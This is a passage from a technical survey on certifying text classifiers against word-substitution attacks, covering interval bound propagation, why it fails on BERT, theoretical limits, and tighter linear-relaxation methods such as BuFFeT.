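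Early in training the weights are close to random and the limits are very wide. Jia and colleagues therefore begin with a box of zero size around the original word and enlarge it gradually, a technique they took over from the work on images. A factor ε rises from 0 to 1 and sets the limits for each coordinate:

lower limit = φ(x_i)_j − ε × (φ(x_i)_j − l_ij)

upper limit = φ(x_i)_j + ε × (u_ij − φ(x_i)_j)

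At ε = 0.5, the box in the example runs from 0.9 to 1.2 in one dimension and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the other. With the old weight of −1, the score lies between 0.4 and 1.6. This range is a useful intermediate target for training, but it does not certify robustness because neither substitute lies inside the smaller box.

The standard schedule raises κ and ε together. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB development reviews when κ, ε or both start at their final values.

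| Schedule | Word-averaging model | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and κ both grow | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Full box from the start | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| Final κ from the start | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| Both final from the start | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

Growing the box while holding κ fixed worked best for all three models. Jia and colleagues conclude that the gradual widening matters, and for the CNN it clearly does. But for the word-averaging model and the LSTM, a full box did great damage while κ was still rising and little when κ was also at its final value. The experiment doesn't show why, but perhaps the ordinary loss, which dominates while κ is small, leads these two models to weights that produce very wide intervals, from which they recover poorly.

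Where the box is drawn in the network also matters. Substitutes can lie in a direction that an axis-parallel box fits poorly. Two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1) need a box of area 1, but if the coordinates are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead, the words lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and their box shrinks to a line segment. Jia and colleagues let the model learn such a transformation by passing each pre-trained GloVe vector through one trainable layer with a ReLU before drawing the box. This is valid as long as the layer handles each word separately, because the program can then run it on every permitted word.

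In the invented network, computing h₁ and h₂ for each of the three words before taking limits leaves h₁ between 0.2 and 1.4 but narrows h₂ from between 0.8 and 2.0 to between 1.2 and 1.4. The score then lies between 0.3 and 1.7, so the review has a certificate without any change to the weights.

Jia and colleagues could not train a CNN to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on the IMDB development reviews when they removed the extra layer or drew the box before it. After certified training, the CNN's extra layer made the boxes narrower, relative to the overall spread of the vectors, for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes, compared with only 54.5% after normal training.

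Albarghouthi describes two theoretical results from 2020 on what interval arithmetic can certify, both for small changes to numerical inputs. If a network is robust but interval arithmetic can't prove it, then another network exists that behaves almost identically and that interval arithmetic can prove robust. But the constructed network is likely to be exponentially large, so the results don't show that one of practical size exists, or that training would find it.

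### When only a few words may change

A box around all the substitution sets suits an attacker who may change every word. Huang and colleagues allow at most δ changes, but the box does not enforce that limit, because it also contains texts in which every word has been changed.

Suppose a text has two words, each represented by the number 0, and an attacker may change one of these numbers to 1. The permitted texts are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box around them is a square that also contains (1, 1), which lies outside the triangle between the three points. If an activation adds the two numbers, its upper limit is 2 for the square and 1 for the triangle.

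A triangle generalised to more dimensions is a simplex. To build one for a whole text, Huang and colleagues join its word vectors into one long vector x₀ and list the M texts p₁ to p_M that differ from it by a single substitution. For δ = 1, the corners of the simplex are x₀ and these M texts. Listing every text with up to δ changes would soon become impractical, so for larger δ they stretch the simplex away from x₀:

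corner m = x₀ + δ × (p_m − x₀)

The stretched simplex contains every permitted text. Suppose δ = 2 and the attacker makes two changes, which move the vector by d₁ and d₂. The altered text is then the midpoint between two corners:

x₀ + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x₀ + 2d₁) + ½(x₀ + 2d₂)

The same averaging works for any δ. If the attacker makes fewer than δ changes, the corner x₀ takes the remaining weight.

A linear function on a simplex reaches its highest and lowest values at corners, and an activation function that never decreases preserves the order of those values. The method can therefore bound a first-layer activation by computing it at all M + 1 corners and taking the smallest and largest results. From the second layer on, it uses the ordinary interval rules. In the AG News experiments, an article had at most 722 variants with one typo and up to 260,282 with two. The simplex needs a few hundred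 corners in either case, and the method evaluates only the first layer at each corner.

Stretching the simplex can loosen the bounds. With δ = 2, the corners in the two-word example are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), although neither number can really exceed 1. An activation that depends only on the first word then has an upper limit of 2, twice what the box would give. The simplex is therefore most useful when δ is small and an activation depends on many words. After the first layer, each activation has a separate interval, and the intervals need not reflect the same δ substitutions. One activation may reach its upper limit through changes at the start of the sentence and another through changes at the end, and the bounds for later layers have to allow for both at once.

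Even so, the limits were good enough for small networks trained with them. On SST with typos, Huang and colleagues could certify about as many sentences for their IBP-trained network as exhaustive enumeration showed to be robust. Their comparison of four training methods did not show this, because its robust accuracies came from enumeration.

For networks trained in other ways, IBP certified very little. Huang and colleagues suspected that the substitutes' vectors were too far apart, which would make the simplex large. They repeated the word-level experiments with counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer and push antonyms apart. The number of examples IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for a normally trained network at δ = 1. Accuracy under attack and robust accuracy also improved, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Counter-fitting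 uses a dictionary to shrink the region before training, whereas the extra layer used by Jia and colleagues learns to shrink it for the specific task.

### Results on IMDB and SNLI

Jia and colleagues tested three models on IMDB and two on SNLI. One IMDB model averages the word vectors of a review and passes the average through a small network. The other two, a CNN and an LSTM, process the vectors first and then average the results. One SNLI model adds up the word vectors of each sentence separately, and the other uses attention to compare words across the two sentences. Jia and colleagues attacked the models with a version of the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues, run for 40 rounds instead of 20. The table gives percentages for 1,000 randomly chosen IMDB test reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test examples.

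| Model | Normal, attack | Normal, certified | Augmented, attack | Augmented, certified | IBP, attack | IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word averaging | 9.6 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 | 0.1 | 35.2 | 0.3 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, word sums | 40.5 | 2.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 | 1.4 | 70.8 | 1.4 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

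(The abstract in the conference's online archive gives 12% and 41% for the normal and augmented baselines on IMDB. The results in the paper by Jia and colleagues are the ones above, which its own abstract rounds to 8% and 35%.)

IBP was almost useless for testing models trained in other ways. It certified only one of 1,000 reviews for the normally trained CNN. After certified training, IBP's certified accuracy was within 0.8 points of accuracy under attack for the CNN, and within 2.3 points for every model. A perfect proof method could therefore certify at most eight more of the 1,000 reviews for the CNN. Better bounds might still help a great deal, mainly by widening the range of models that training can produce.

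The 74.2% figure comes from a sample of 1,000 reviews, so it has a margin of error of nearly three points as an estimate for IMDB reviews in general. The certificates also cover somewhat smaller substitution sets than the ones used in training. At test time, a language model (here, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is) removed substitutes that fitted badly with the six words on either side. Jia and colleagues trained the classifier against the unfiltered lists so that it wouldn't specialise in the choices of one language model.

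Certificates were much quicker to compute than attacks. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds for the CNN with certified training, while the genetic search took over 3 hours on the same reviews. Each pass over the training data took two to four times as long in certified training as in normal training, which is comparable to adversarial training with a few gradient steps.

Certified training also changed which attacks succeeded. The normally trained CNN sometimes failed after a tiny edit. It correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but changed its answer when "discovered" replaced "found". Other attacks needed many edits. In one review, the search changed 15 words, turning "looked very cheesy" into "seemed supremely dorky". After certified training, if changing a couple of words did not fool the model, the search almost always failed. One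 would expect a method that accounts for all the substitutions at once to prevent attacks that accumulate many small effects.

The attack succeeded against the CNN with certified training mostly on reviews that the model had classified with low confidence. Of the development reviews that the attack turned from right to wrong, only 14% had started with more than 70% confidence in the correct label. The figure was 92% for the normally trained CNN and 87% for the one trained with data augmentation.

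Training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the word-sum model on SNLI. A smaller κ makes this drop smaller but also gains less robustness.

Overfitting to the training reviews doesn't seem to explain the loss in accuracy. The CNN with certified training reached only 86% clean accuracy on those reviews, below the 89% that the normally trained CNN achieved on reviews it had never seen. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the many possible substitutions may act as noise, but point out that a large enough network should still fit the training data. They think better optimisation or tighter bounds might raise training accuracy. Loose bounds would lower it because U penalises the model for combinations of activations that no text can produce.

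The LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy on IMDB, at 63.0%. It updates its state at every word, so an error in the limits at the start of a review can grow through hundreds of further steps. To test whether certified training prevents an LSTM from retaining information over many steps, Jia and colleagues trained one to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but only after 50 passes of normal training before the box began to grow. The sequences had three to ten words, so the result shows that such a model can retain information across words the attacker controls, but not that it can do so over the length of a film review.

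All of these networks were small, and the attention model compares two sentences without stacking many attention layers. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen as networks became deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result for BERT.

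## Why interval bounds fail on BERT and other Transformers

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports tests of IBP on a CNN and BERT, using the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues. The CNN reached a certified accuracy of 68.60% on IMDB and 83.81% on Yelp, a dataset of business reviews. For BERT, the results table lists "N.A." on both datasets. The paper attributes this to the intervals growing exponentially with the number of layers until they are too loose to use. That is plausible, but BERT differs from the CNN in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that depth is the only cause.

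Other groups ruled BERT out in advance. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, considered large pre-trained models too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time. Jones and colleagues said certified training would not work with BERT because of its subword pieces, activation function and depth, but they offered these reasons as background and did not measure any of them. Some of the obstacles need only a better bounding rule or a modest change to the model, while others come from keeping a separate interval for every activation.

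### Growth from layer to layer

Shi and colleagues measured how quickly IBP deteriorates in small Transformers. They used ordinary training to teach networks of one, two and three layers, from scratch, to label reviews as positive or negative. They then let the vector of a single word move in any direction and computed the largest distance, or radius, at which IBP could still prove that the label stays the same. Distance here means the largest change in any one coordinate. For comparison, they tried every vocabulary word at that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The table gives averages over the positions in ten correctly classified sentences.

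| Data | Layers | Clean accuracy (%) | Radius proved by IBP | Distance to nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 91.5 | 0.00031 | 0.155 |
| | 2 | 91.5 | 0.00000022 | 0.161 |
| | 3 | 91.6 | 0.00000000071 | 0.187 |
| SST | 1 | 83.2 | 0.00027 | 0.111 |
| | 2 | 83.5 | 0.00000038 | 0.105 |
| | 3 | 83.9 | 0.00000000067 | 0.101 |

Each extra layer divided IBP's radius by between 300 and 1,400, while the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed. The true radius could be smaller than that distance, shown in the last column, because the network might also misclassify a point between words. But it must still be far larger than IBP's radius. Linear relaxation, a tighter method, proved an average radius of 0.006 for the three-layer Yelp network, more than eight million times IBP's.

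If every further layer divided the radius by 300, IBP could prove nothing about BERT, which has 12 layers, beyond a distance of about 10^−31. That is far too small to change a word vector stored in ordinary 32-bit numbers. This is only a rough extrapolation, since BERT is also wider than these networks and was trained differently. The experiment also made the task easier for IBP by letting only one word move. When Shi and colleagues let two words move, in somewhat shorter sentences, the radius fell by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.6. An attacker who can replace every word can move all of them, and over much larger distances.

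However, these networks had not had certified training. IBP was also almost useless on the CNN of Jia and colleagues until it was given certified training. Whether such training could make IBP useful on a Transformer depends on why the intervals grow.

### Why depth is so costly

If all the inputs to an affine operation have the same radius, the operation multiplies that radius by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose an activation has 768 inputs, as many of BERT's do, with random weights centered on zero and a standard deviation of 0.04. The absolute values then add up to about 25, so the output's interval is about 25 times as wide as each input's. Independent random errors in the inputs would mostly cancel, so the output's error would typically be only about 1.1 times as large as each input's, which is 0.04 times the square root of 768.

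The factor of 25 is correct for a single affine operation, because some point in the input box has all 768 inputs at their worst values at once. The error starts at the next operation, where IBP computes bounds as if all the activations could reach their worst values together, although each needs a different point in the box. This loss is easy to calculate without activation functions, because consecutive affine operations then amount to a single one whose weights are the product of the weight matrices. Positive and negative terms partly cancel in that product, but IBP multiplies the absolute values of the weights, which prevents any cancellation.

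| Affine operations in a row | True worst-case growth | Growth under IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 27 | 600 |
| 4 | 33 | 360,000 |

Information from a word passes through four affine operations in each BERT layer, two in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part that follows. The table is only illustrative because it assumes random weights and leaves out activation functions, normalisation and residual connections (which add the input of a block of operations to its output).

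Residual connections don't remove the problem, because IBP treats a block's input and output as unrelated. Albarghouthi's example of adding −x to x shows the same error. Normalisation shrinks the intervals, but it also shrinks the differences between activations that carry the model's information. Scaling down all the weights has the same drawback. In the illustration, the interval grows about 22 times as fast as a typical signal, whatever the standard deviation of the weights.

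Training can still reduce this ratio by concentrating the weights on a few inputs. If only ten of the 768 weights are non-zero and they are equally large, the ratio falls from 22 to about 3. If only one is non-zero, it falls to 1. Intervals can therefore analyse some deep networks, but only those whose layers combine few inputs or combine them in ways that leave little to cancel. BERT wasn't pre-trained to have such layers, so its depth rules out certifying an ordinary BERT with intervals.

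### Attention

Attention brings two further sources of error. The first, which is easy to repair, comes from bounding each attention weight separately, even though the weights must add up to one. Suppose two positions have scores between −1 and 1, and the number to be averaged is exactly 1 at both. The average is then always 1, but the softmax rule puts each weight between 0.12 and 0.88, and adding the products gives an interval from 0.24 to 1.76. With 200 positions and the same range of scores, the interval runs from 0.14 to 7.2.

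A program can correct this because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers being averaged. In the example, this rule gives exactly 1 for any number of positions.

The attention scores are harder to bound. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each position, then takes the dot product of one position's query with another's key. Both vectors are uncertain, a difficulty that Shi and colleagues call cross-nonlinearity. In BERT, each query and key contains 64 numbers, and the model divides their dot product by 8.

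Suppose that each of these numbers lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Each product then lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and the score has an interval 3.2 wide. If two positions have the same score interval, each could receive a weight anywhere from 0.04 to 0.96. If the numbers instead lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the score interval is 16 wide, and either position could receive almost all of the weight or almost none. Once the intervals are wide enough for a query and a key to each take either sign, doubling their widths roughly quadruples the width of their product's interval.

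The rule for averages limits how loose the bounds can get, because the output can't leave the range of the numbers being averaged. But if any position could receive almost all of the weight, the bounds allow for every mixture of positions, so they no longer contain any information about which words the model attends to. A proof could then succeed only if the answer would be right whichever words the model attended to, and such a model would gain little from attention.

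Queries and keys also come from the same text, so many combinations of their extreme values are impossible, but separate intervals can't rule them out. A better rule for multiplying two intervals wouldn't help, because the four-product rule is already exact for independent factors.

Attention also spreads uncertainty across the text. In a CNN, replacing a word affects only the activations at nearby positions until the network combines the positions at the end. In a Transformer, each position can attend to every other, so one changed word makes the activations at all positions uncertain after the first attention step. Shi and colleagues call this cross-position dependency. The next layer then computes its queries, keys and averages from intervals at every position, even if the attacker can change only one word.

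### Layer normalisation

BERT normalises its activations after looking up the word vectors and twice in each layer, or 25 times in all. At each position, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 768 activations from each one and divides by their standard deviation:

normalised z_j = (z_j − mean) / standard deviation

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from the activations, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the results with learned weights. Subtracting the mean is an affine operation, but dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble for interval bounds because the numerator and denominator depend on the same activations.

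Suppose there are two activations, z₁ between 2 and 4 and z₂ between 0 and 1. Since z₁ is always larger, the normalised values are always 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic puts both the standard deviation and z₁ minus the mean between 0.5 and 2. Dividing one interval by the other gives a range of 0.25 to 4 for the normalised value of z₁, which is always 1.

If the two input intervals overlap, the lower limit on the standard deviation is zero. Normalisation adds a tiny constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, so the computed limits on the normalised values are finite but can reach millions. A program can cut them back here too, because with 768 activations every normalised value must lie within √767, or about 27.7, of zero. But an interval from −27.7 to 27.7 is still too wide to be useful in a proof.

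Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the division out of layer normalisation in their Transformers. This tightened the bounds and kept clean accuracy about the same. Layer normalisation is therefore a modest obstacle for a small network trained from scratch. Removing the division from BERT is much more disruptive, because each layer's pre-trained weights were learned with normalised inputs.

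### The activation function is not a serious obstacle

Interval bounds are tractable for BERT's activation functions, although Jones and colleagues state that these functions make bounds intractable because they are non-monotonic, meaning they rise in some places and fall in others. BERT's feed-forward layers use the GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As x increases, the GELU falls slightly below zero to its only minimum, about −0.170 at x ≈ −0.752, and then rises.

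Over any interval, a function of this shape has its highest value at one of the two ends. The GELU's lowest value is −0.170 if the interval contains −0.752, and otherwise is also at an end. For x between −2 and 1, the GELU equals −0.046 at the lower end and 0.841 at the upper end, so the correct limits are −0.170 and 0.841. Using only the two ends, as the rule for increasing functions does, would give an invalid lower limit of −0.046. Checking whether the interval contains −0.752 fixes this and makes the resulting limits exact.

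The claim may refer to the existing formulas, which covered only functions that never decrease. Shi and colleagues used ReLUs in their feed-forward layers. But they also worked out bounds for x², which has a single minimum too, to study unmodified layer normalisation.

### Subword pieces

IBP computes one box for each position, so every permitted text must have the same number of positions. BERT splits words into subword pieces, so substituting a word can change that number.

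An extra piece also shifts every piece after it. Suppose each word in a text takes up one or two pieces, depending on the attacker's choice. The eleventh word can then begin anywhere from position 11 to position 21, and position 15 can hold a piece of any word from the eighth to the fifteenth. The box for position 15 would have to contain the vectors of all these unrelated words. BERT also adds a different learned vector at each position, so even an unchanged word has a different input vector when it moves.

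Several changes would restore a fixed number of positions:

- The defender could permit only substitutes with the same number of pieces as the original. This may cost little for common synonyms, which BERT often stores whole, but it would exclude most misspellings. The certificate would also cover a smaller perturbation set.
- The model could reserve a fixed number of places for each word and ignore the empty ones. BERT would need further training to get used to the new numbering, and the longest permitted spelling would determine how many places to reserve.
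- The model could combine the pieces of each word into a single vector before the first layer. IBP could then draw its box around the combined vectors, but BERT would again need to adapt.
- A new Transformer could use one vector per word, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, at the price of giving up BERT's pre-training.

Jones and colleagues' encodings avoid the problem by replacing altered words before BERT tokenises them. Subword pieces are therefore an engineering obstacle, more serious for typos than for synonyms. None of the four changes would narrow the intervals in later layers.

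### Pre-trained vectors and pre-trained weights

Even for small networks, the success of interval bounds depended heavily on the word vectors inside the first box, which is why Jia and colleagues needed a trainable layer before it. When Huang and colleagues switched to counter-fitted vectors, certified and robust accuracy rose even for the network trained with IBP, so training against the bounds had not fully made up for badly placed vectors.

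One advantage of BERT is that it processes each position separately until the first attention step. It looks up the word's vector, adds the position's vector, normalises the result and computes a query, a key and the numbers to be averaged. If the positions are fixed, a program can run these steps for every permitted word and draw the boxes around the results, so the first normalisation and the first affine operation add no looseness. Jia and colleagues used the same method for their trainable layer, and it needs no change to the weights.

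This technique works only before the first attention step, though. From then on, the vector at each position depends on the whole text, so there is no longer a short list of possible vectors to enclose. Huang and colleagues excluded such context-dependent vectors from their method. Bringing synonyms closer together in BERT's input would narrow the boxes at the start, but no plausible rearrangement of the input vectors would narrow them enough. By the third layer of the small Transformers, IBP's radius was already more than a hundred million times smaller than the distance to a harmful word.

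That leaves certified training, which would have to change weights throughout the network. It made even the small CNN of Jia and colleagues underfit its training reviews. The damage could be greater for BERT, because most of what makes it accurate is already in its weights before fine-tuning. Minimizing the loss would favour weights that combine few inputs, hardly vary the attention and shrink differences between words, regardless of what BERT had learned from unlabelled text. If the resulting 12-layer network were only as accurate as a small CNN, there would be little reason to start from BERT.

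This is a prediction based on how the loss works, because none of these experiments measured how much of its pre-training a Transformer keeps under certified training. Enlarging the box gradually from a tiny size, as Jia and colleagues did, might protect some of it, but the early boxes would have to be extremely small. Suppose that the full box extends 0.1 from the original vector and that training enlarges it in 10,000 equal steps. The first step already allows a movement of 0.00001, about 14,000 times the radius that could be proved with IBP for the three-layer Yelp network. The interval loss would therefore mainly measure the looseness of the bounds from almost the first step.

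### What theory rules out

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that some loss of precision is unavoidable, whatever the weights. In their main example, the points −2 and 2 on a line have a negative label, and the point 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could give the right answer at every distance below 1 from each point. But they proved that no feed-forward ReLU network, of any size, allows interval arithmetic to verify this for all distances below 1.

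A simple network illustrates the problem:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Suppose the correct label is positive for x between −1 and 1 and negative outside. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|, so it classifies every input correctly. For x between −r and r, interval arithmetic puts each ReLU between 0 and r and the output between 1 − 2r and 1. It can therefore prove the positive label only for r below 0.5, half the true distance from 0 to the decision boundary. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they can't both be positive.

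Other weights can do better, but never perfectly. Any continuous score that is negative just outside the interval from −1 to 1 and positive just inside must be zero at both ends. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, then interval arithmetic on some smaller interval strictly between them produces a range that contains this output. In the example, the computed range for some interval strictly inside −1 to 1 must therefore contain zero, so interval arithmetic can't prove that the score is positive on that interval, even though it is positive at every point.

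The theorem rules out proofs that cover every distance up to the boundary. It still allows proofs at any fixed smaller distance, such as 0.99, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results that a network suited to interval arithmetic can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Mirman and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, certified accuracy was about 60% and ordinary accuracy was more than 95%. The theorem alone doesn't explain much of that gap, because image experiments usually allow changes far smaller than half the distance between images of different classes.

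The connection with word substitutions is even weaker, because permitted words are separate points and a classifier doesn't need to be right all the way to a boundary between them. The theorem also covers networks made of affine operations and ReLUs, so it doesn't apply directly to the products and softmax in attention. Mirman and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't carry over to non-monotonic activation functions such as the absolute value, but in their preliminary experiments, replacing ReLUs with such functions made neither training nor proofs easier.

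Their second theorem matters more in practice but applies only to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Suppose the points to be classified are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and the proofs must hold up to a distance α from each point, where α is at most 1. Interval arithmetic then fails for every such network once there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up, which is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. Some one-hidden-layer networks do classify all the points robustly, so the failure is due entirely to interval arithmetic.

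According to Mirman and colleagues, earlier work had shown that networks with two hidden layers can already approximate functions accurately under interval arithmetic. Extra layers therefore increase what can be proved with intervals when the weights can be chosen freely, whereas they had the opposite effect in the trained Transformers. The theorems don't rule out an accurate Transformer with interval certificates, but they offer no practical way to obtain one from BERT. Mirman and colleagues also cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into a form that can be analysed with intervals is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

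## Tighter bounds than intervals, 2020–2026

An interval shows how far an activation can move but not which input words move it, so the bounds for later layers combine extremes that no single text produces. Linear relaxation keeps some of the missing information by bounding each activation above and below with linear functions of the input. The program converts these functions into numbers only when it needs an upper or lower limit.

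IBP failed to certify the invented one-word network, but substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ into the score before computing its bounds produced a certificate. Linear relaxation makes such substitutions at every layer, so positive and negative terms can cancel before the program takes absolute values.

A ReLU whose input can fall on either side of zero needs one line above it and one below. If the input z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The area between the upper and lower lines is 6 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1, so α = 1 looks better here, but a smaller area doesn't always give a tighter bound on the final score.

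### Carrying linear bounds through attention

Shi and colleagues extended this method to Transformers. They look for a linear lower bound on the margin as a function of a word vector x that the attacker may move:

margin ≥ a · x + c

If the vector may move a distance of at most ε from its original position x₀, the lowest value of this bound is:

a · x₀ + c − ε × (size of a)

The size of a is the sum of the absolute values of its entries when ε limits the change in each coordinate, and its Euclidean length when ε limits the Euclidean distance. If several words may change, the program subtracts one such term for each.

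Carrying this bound through attention takes several steps. The queries, keys and values are affine functions of the activations before them, so their linear bounds follow directly. An attention score is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers, and each product needs a plane above it and a plane below it. The exponential in the softmax curves upwards, so the chord between its two end values lies above it and any tangent lies below it. To divide by the sum of the exponentials, the program bounds the sum's reciprocal in the same way and then multiplies. The final weighted average is another sum of products, so the program bounds it as it does the attention scores.

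The planes for a product come from a short piece of algebra. Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k lies between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k_U − k can be negative, so multiplying them gives a number that is at least zero. Rearranging (q − q_L)(k_U − k) ≥ 0 yields the upper plane:

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U

The lower plane follows from (q − q_L)(k − k_L) ≥ 0:

qk ≥ k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L

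For q between 1 and 2 and k between −1 and 1, the upper plane is q + k − 1. The inequality (q_U − q)(k − k_L) ≥ 0 gives a second, equally valid upper plane, −q + 2k + 2.

| q | k | True product | q + k − 1 | −q + 2k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each plane is exact at three corners and too high by 2 at the fourth. Both planes lie an average of 0.5 above the product over the rectangle. Shi and colleagues always use the first plane.

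Bounds can be carried through a network backward or forward. A backward pass starts from a late activation and replaces each layer's activations with linear functions of the previous layer's, until only the input remains. A forward pass writes every activation directly as a function of the changeable words. Backward passes usually give tighter bounds, but because attention connects every position to every other, they need a number of coefficient tables that grows with the square of the sentence length. Shi and colleagues therefore use a forward pass for attention and a backward pass for everything else, which makes the number of tables proportional to the length.

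In a test on small Yelp models, the forward pass alone proved an average Euclidean radius of 0.599 in 12.4 seconds, and the backward pass alone proved 0.947 in 140.4 seconds. The combination proved 0.946 in 26.0 seconds, almost the same radius as the backward pass in less than a fifth of the time.

The next table shows how the proved radius, measured as Euclidean distance, changes with depth in the main experiment. The fourth column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the label when only one word is replaced.

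| Data | Layers | Radius, one word | Nearest harmful word | Radius as share of that distance | Radius, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% | 0.290 |
| | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% | 0.078 |
| | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% | 0.035 |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% | 0.229 |
| | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% | 0.149 |
| | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% | 0.083 |

Each extra layer divides the one-word radius by 1.4 to 3.2, compared with hundreds for IBP. The bounds still loosen with depth, while the distance to a harmful word stays about the same. Letting a second word change roughly halves the radius, even though the two-word tests used shorter sentences.

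### Choosing between two planes

Which upper plane works better depends on what the network does with the product afterwards. Suppose a later layer computes qk − q, whose true maximum over the rectangle is 0. Replacing qk with the first plane gives k − 1, whose maximum is also 0, but the second plane gives −2q + 2k + 2, whose maximum is 2. For qk − 2k, the second plane is better because it gives the true maximum of 1, while the first gives 2.

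Taking the lower of the two planes at every point would be tighter than either, but the result has a fold in it and is no longer linear. A program that tracked both sides of every fold would face a number of cases that grows exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by writing the lower of two planes U₁ and U₂ as a ReLU:

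min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

They then replace the ReLU with its linear lower bound, α(U₁ − U₂). The result is a weighted average of the two planes:

qk ≤ (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, with α between 0 and 1

Setting α to 0 gives the plane that Shi and colleagues use. At α = 0.5 the example's upper plane becomes 1.5k + 0.5, which is too high by 1 at two corners instead of by 2 at one corner. Lower planes work the same way. Any choice of α gives a valid bound, so the worst a poor choice can do is make a proof fail.

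Liu and colleagues' method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The faster one, r-BuFFeT, picks one of the two planes for each product with a rule borrowed from ordinary ReLU networks. It computes the range of U₁ − U₂ and chooses the α that leaves the smaller area around the ReLU. In the example, U₁ − U₂ equals 2q − k − 3 and runs from −2 to 2, so the two areas are equal. The same tie occurs for every product if the program computes this range from the limits on q and k that define the planes, because both ends then lie (q_U − q_L)(k_U − k_L) away from zero. The rule can favor one plane only when the program has a tighter range for the difference. It doesn't determine which plane to use in a tie, so it alone doesn't explain why r-BuFFeT improves on the fixed plane.

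The slower version, o-BuFFeT, starts with random values of α and improves them with gradient steps like those used to train a network. Each step raises the proved lower limit on the margin, and the search stops when that limit becomes positive. In one Yelp example, o-BuFFeT proved the prediction robust after about 800 steps, while the fixed plane failed to do so. In another, o-BuFFeT's bounds started much looser than the fixed plane's and took about 600 steps to become tighter. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the fixed plane's values in future, which would probably save time.

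They tested networks with one, two, three and six layers, and a four-layer version of TinyBERT, a small model that other researchers had trained to imitate BERT. As in the earlier experiments, their standard networks omitted the division in layer normalisation. They ran 140 tests on each of ten models. Each test moved one word's vector, with a limit on the sum of the changes to its coordinates.

With one layer, BuFFeT hardly improved the radius. With six layers, r-BuFFeT proved radii up to 1.8 times as large as the fixed plane did, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest radius was about 2.7 times that of the fixed plane. These are the largest gains in any test, so they don't show the typical gain. r-BuFFeT did worse than the fixed plane in a few tests, and o-BuFFeT did worse in one. The average times to find the largest provable radius, in seconds on two graphics processors,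 were as follows.

| Model | SST, fixed plane | SST, r-BuFFeT | SST, o-BuFFeT | Yelp, fixed plane | Yelp, r-BuFFeT | Yelp, o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

### Zonotopes and the softmax

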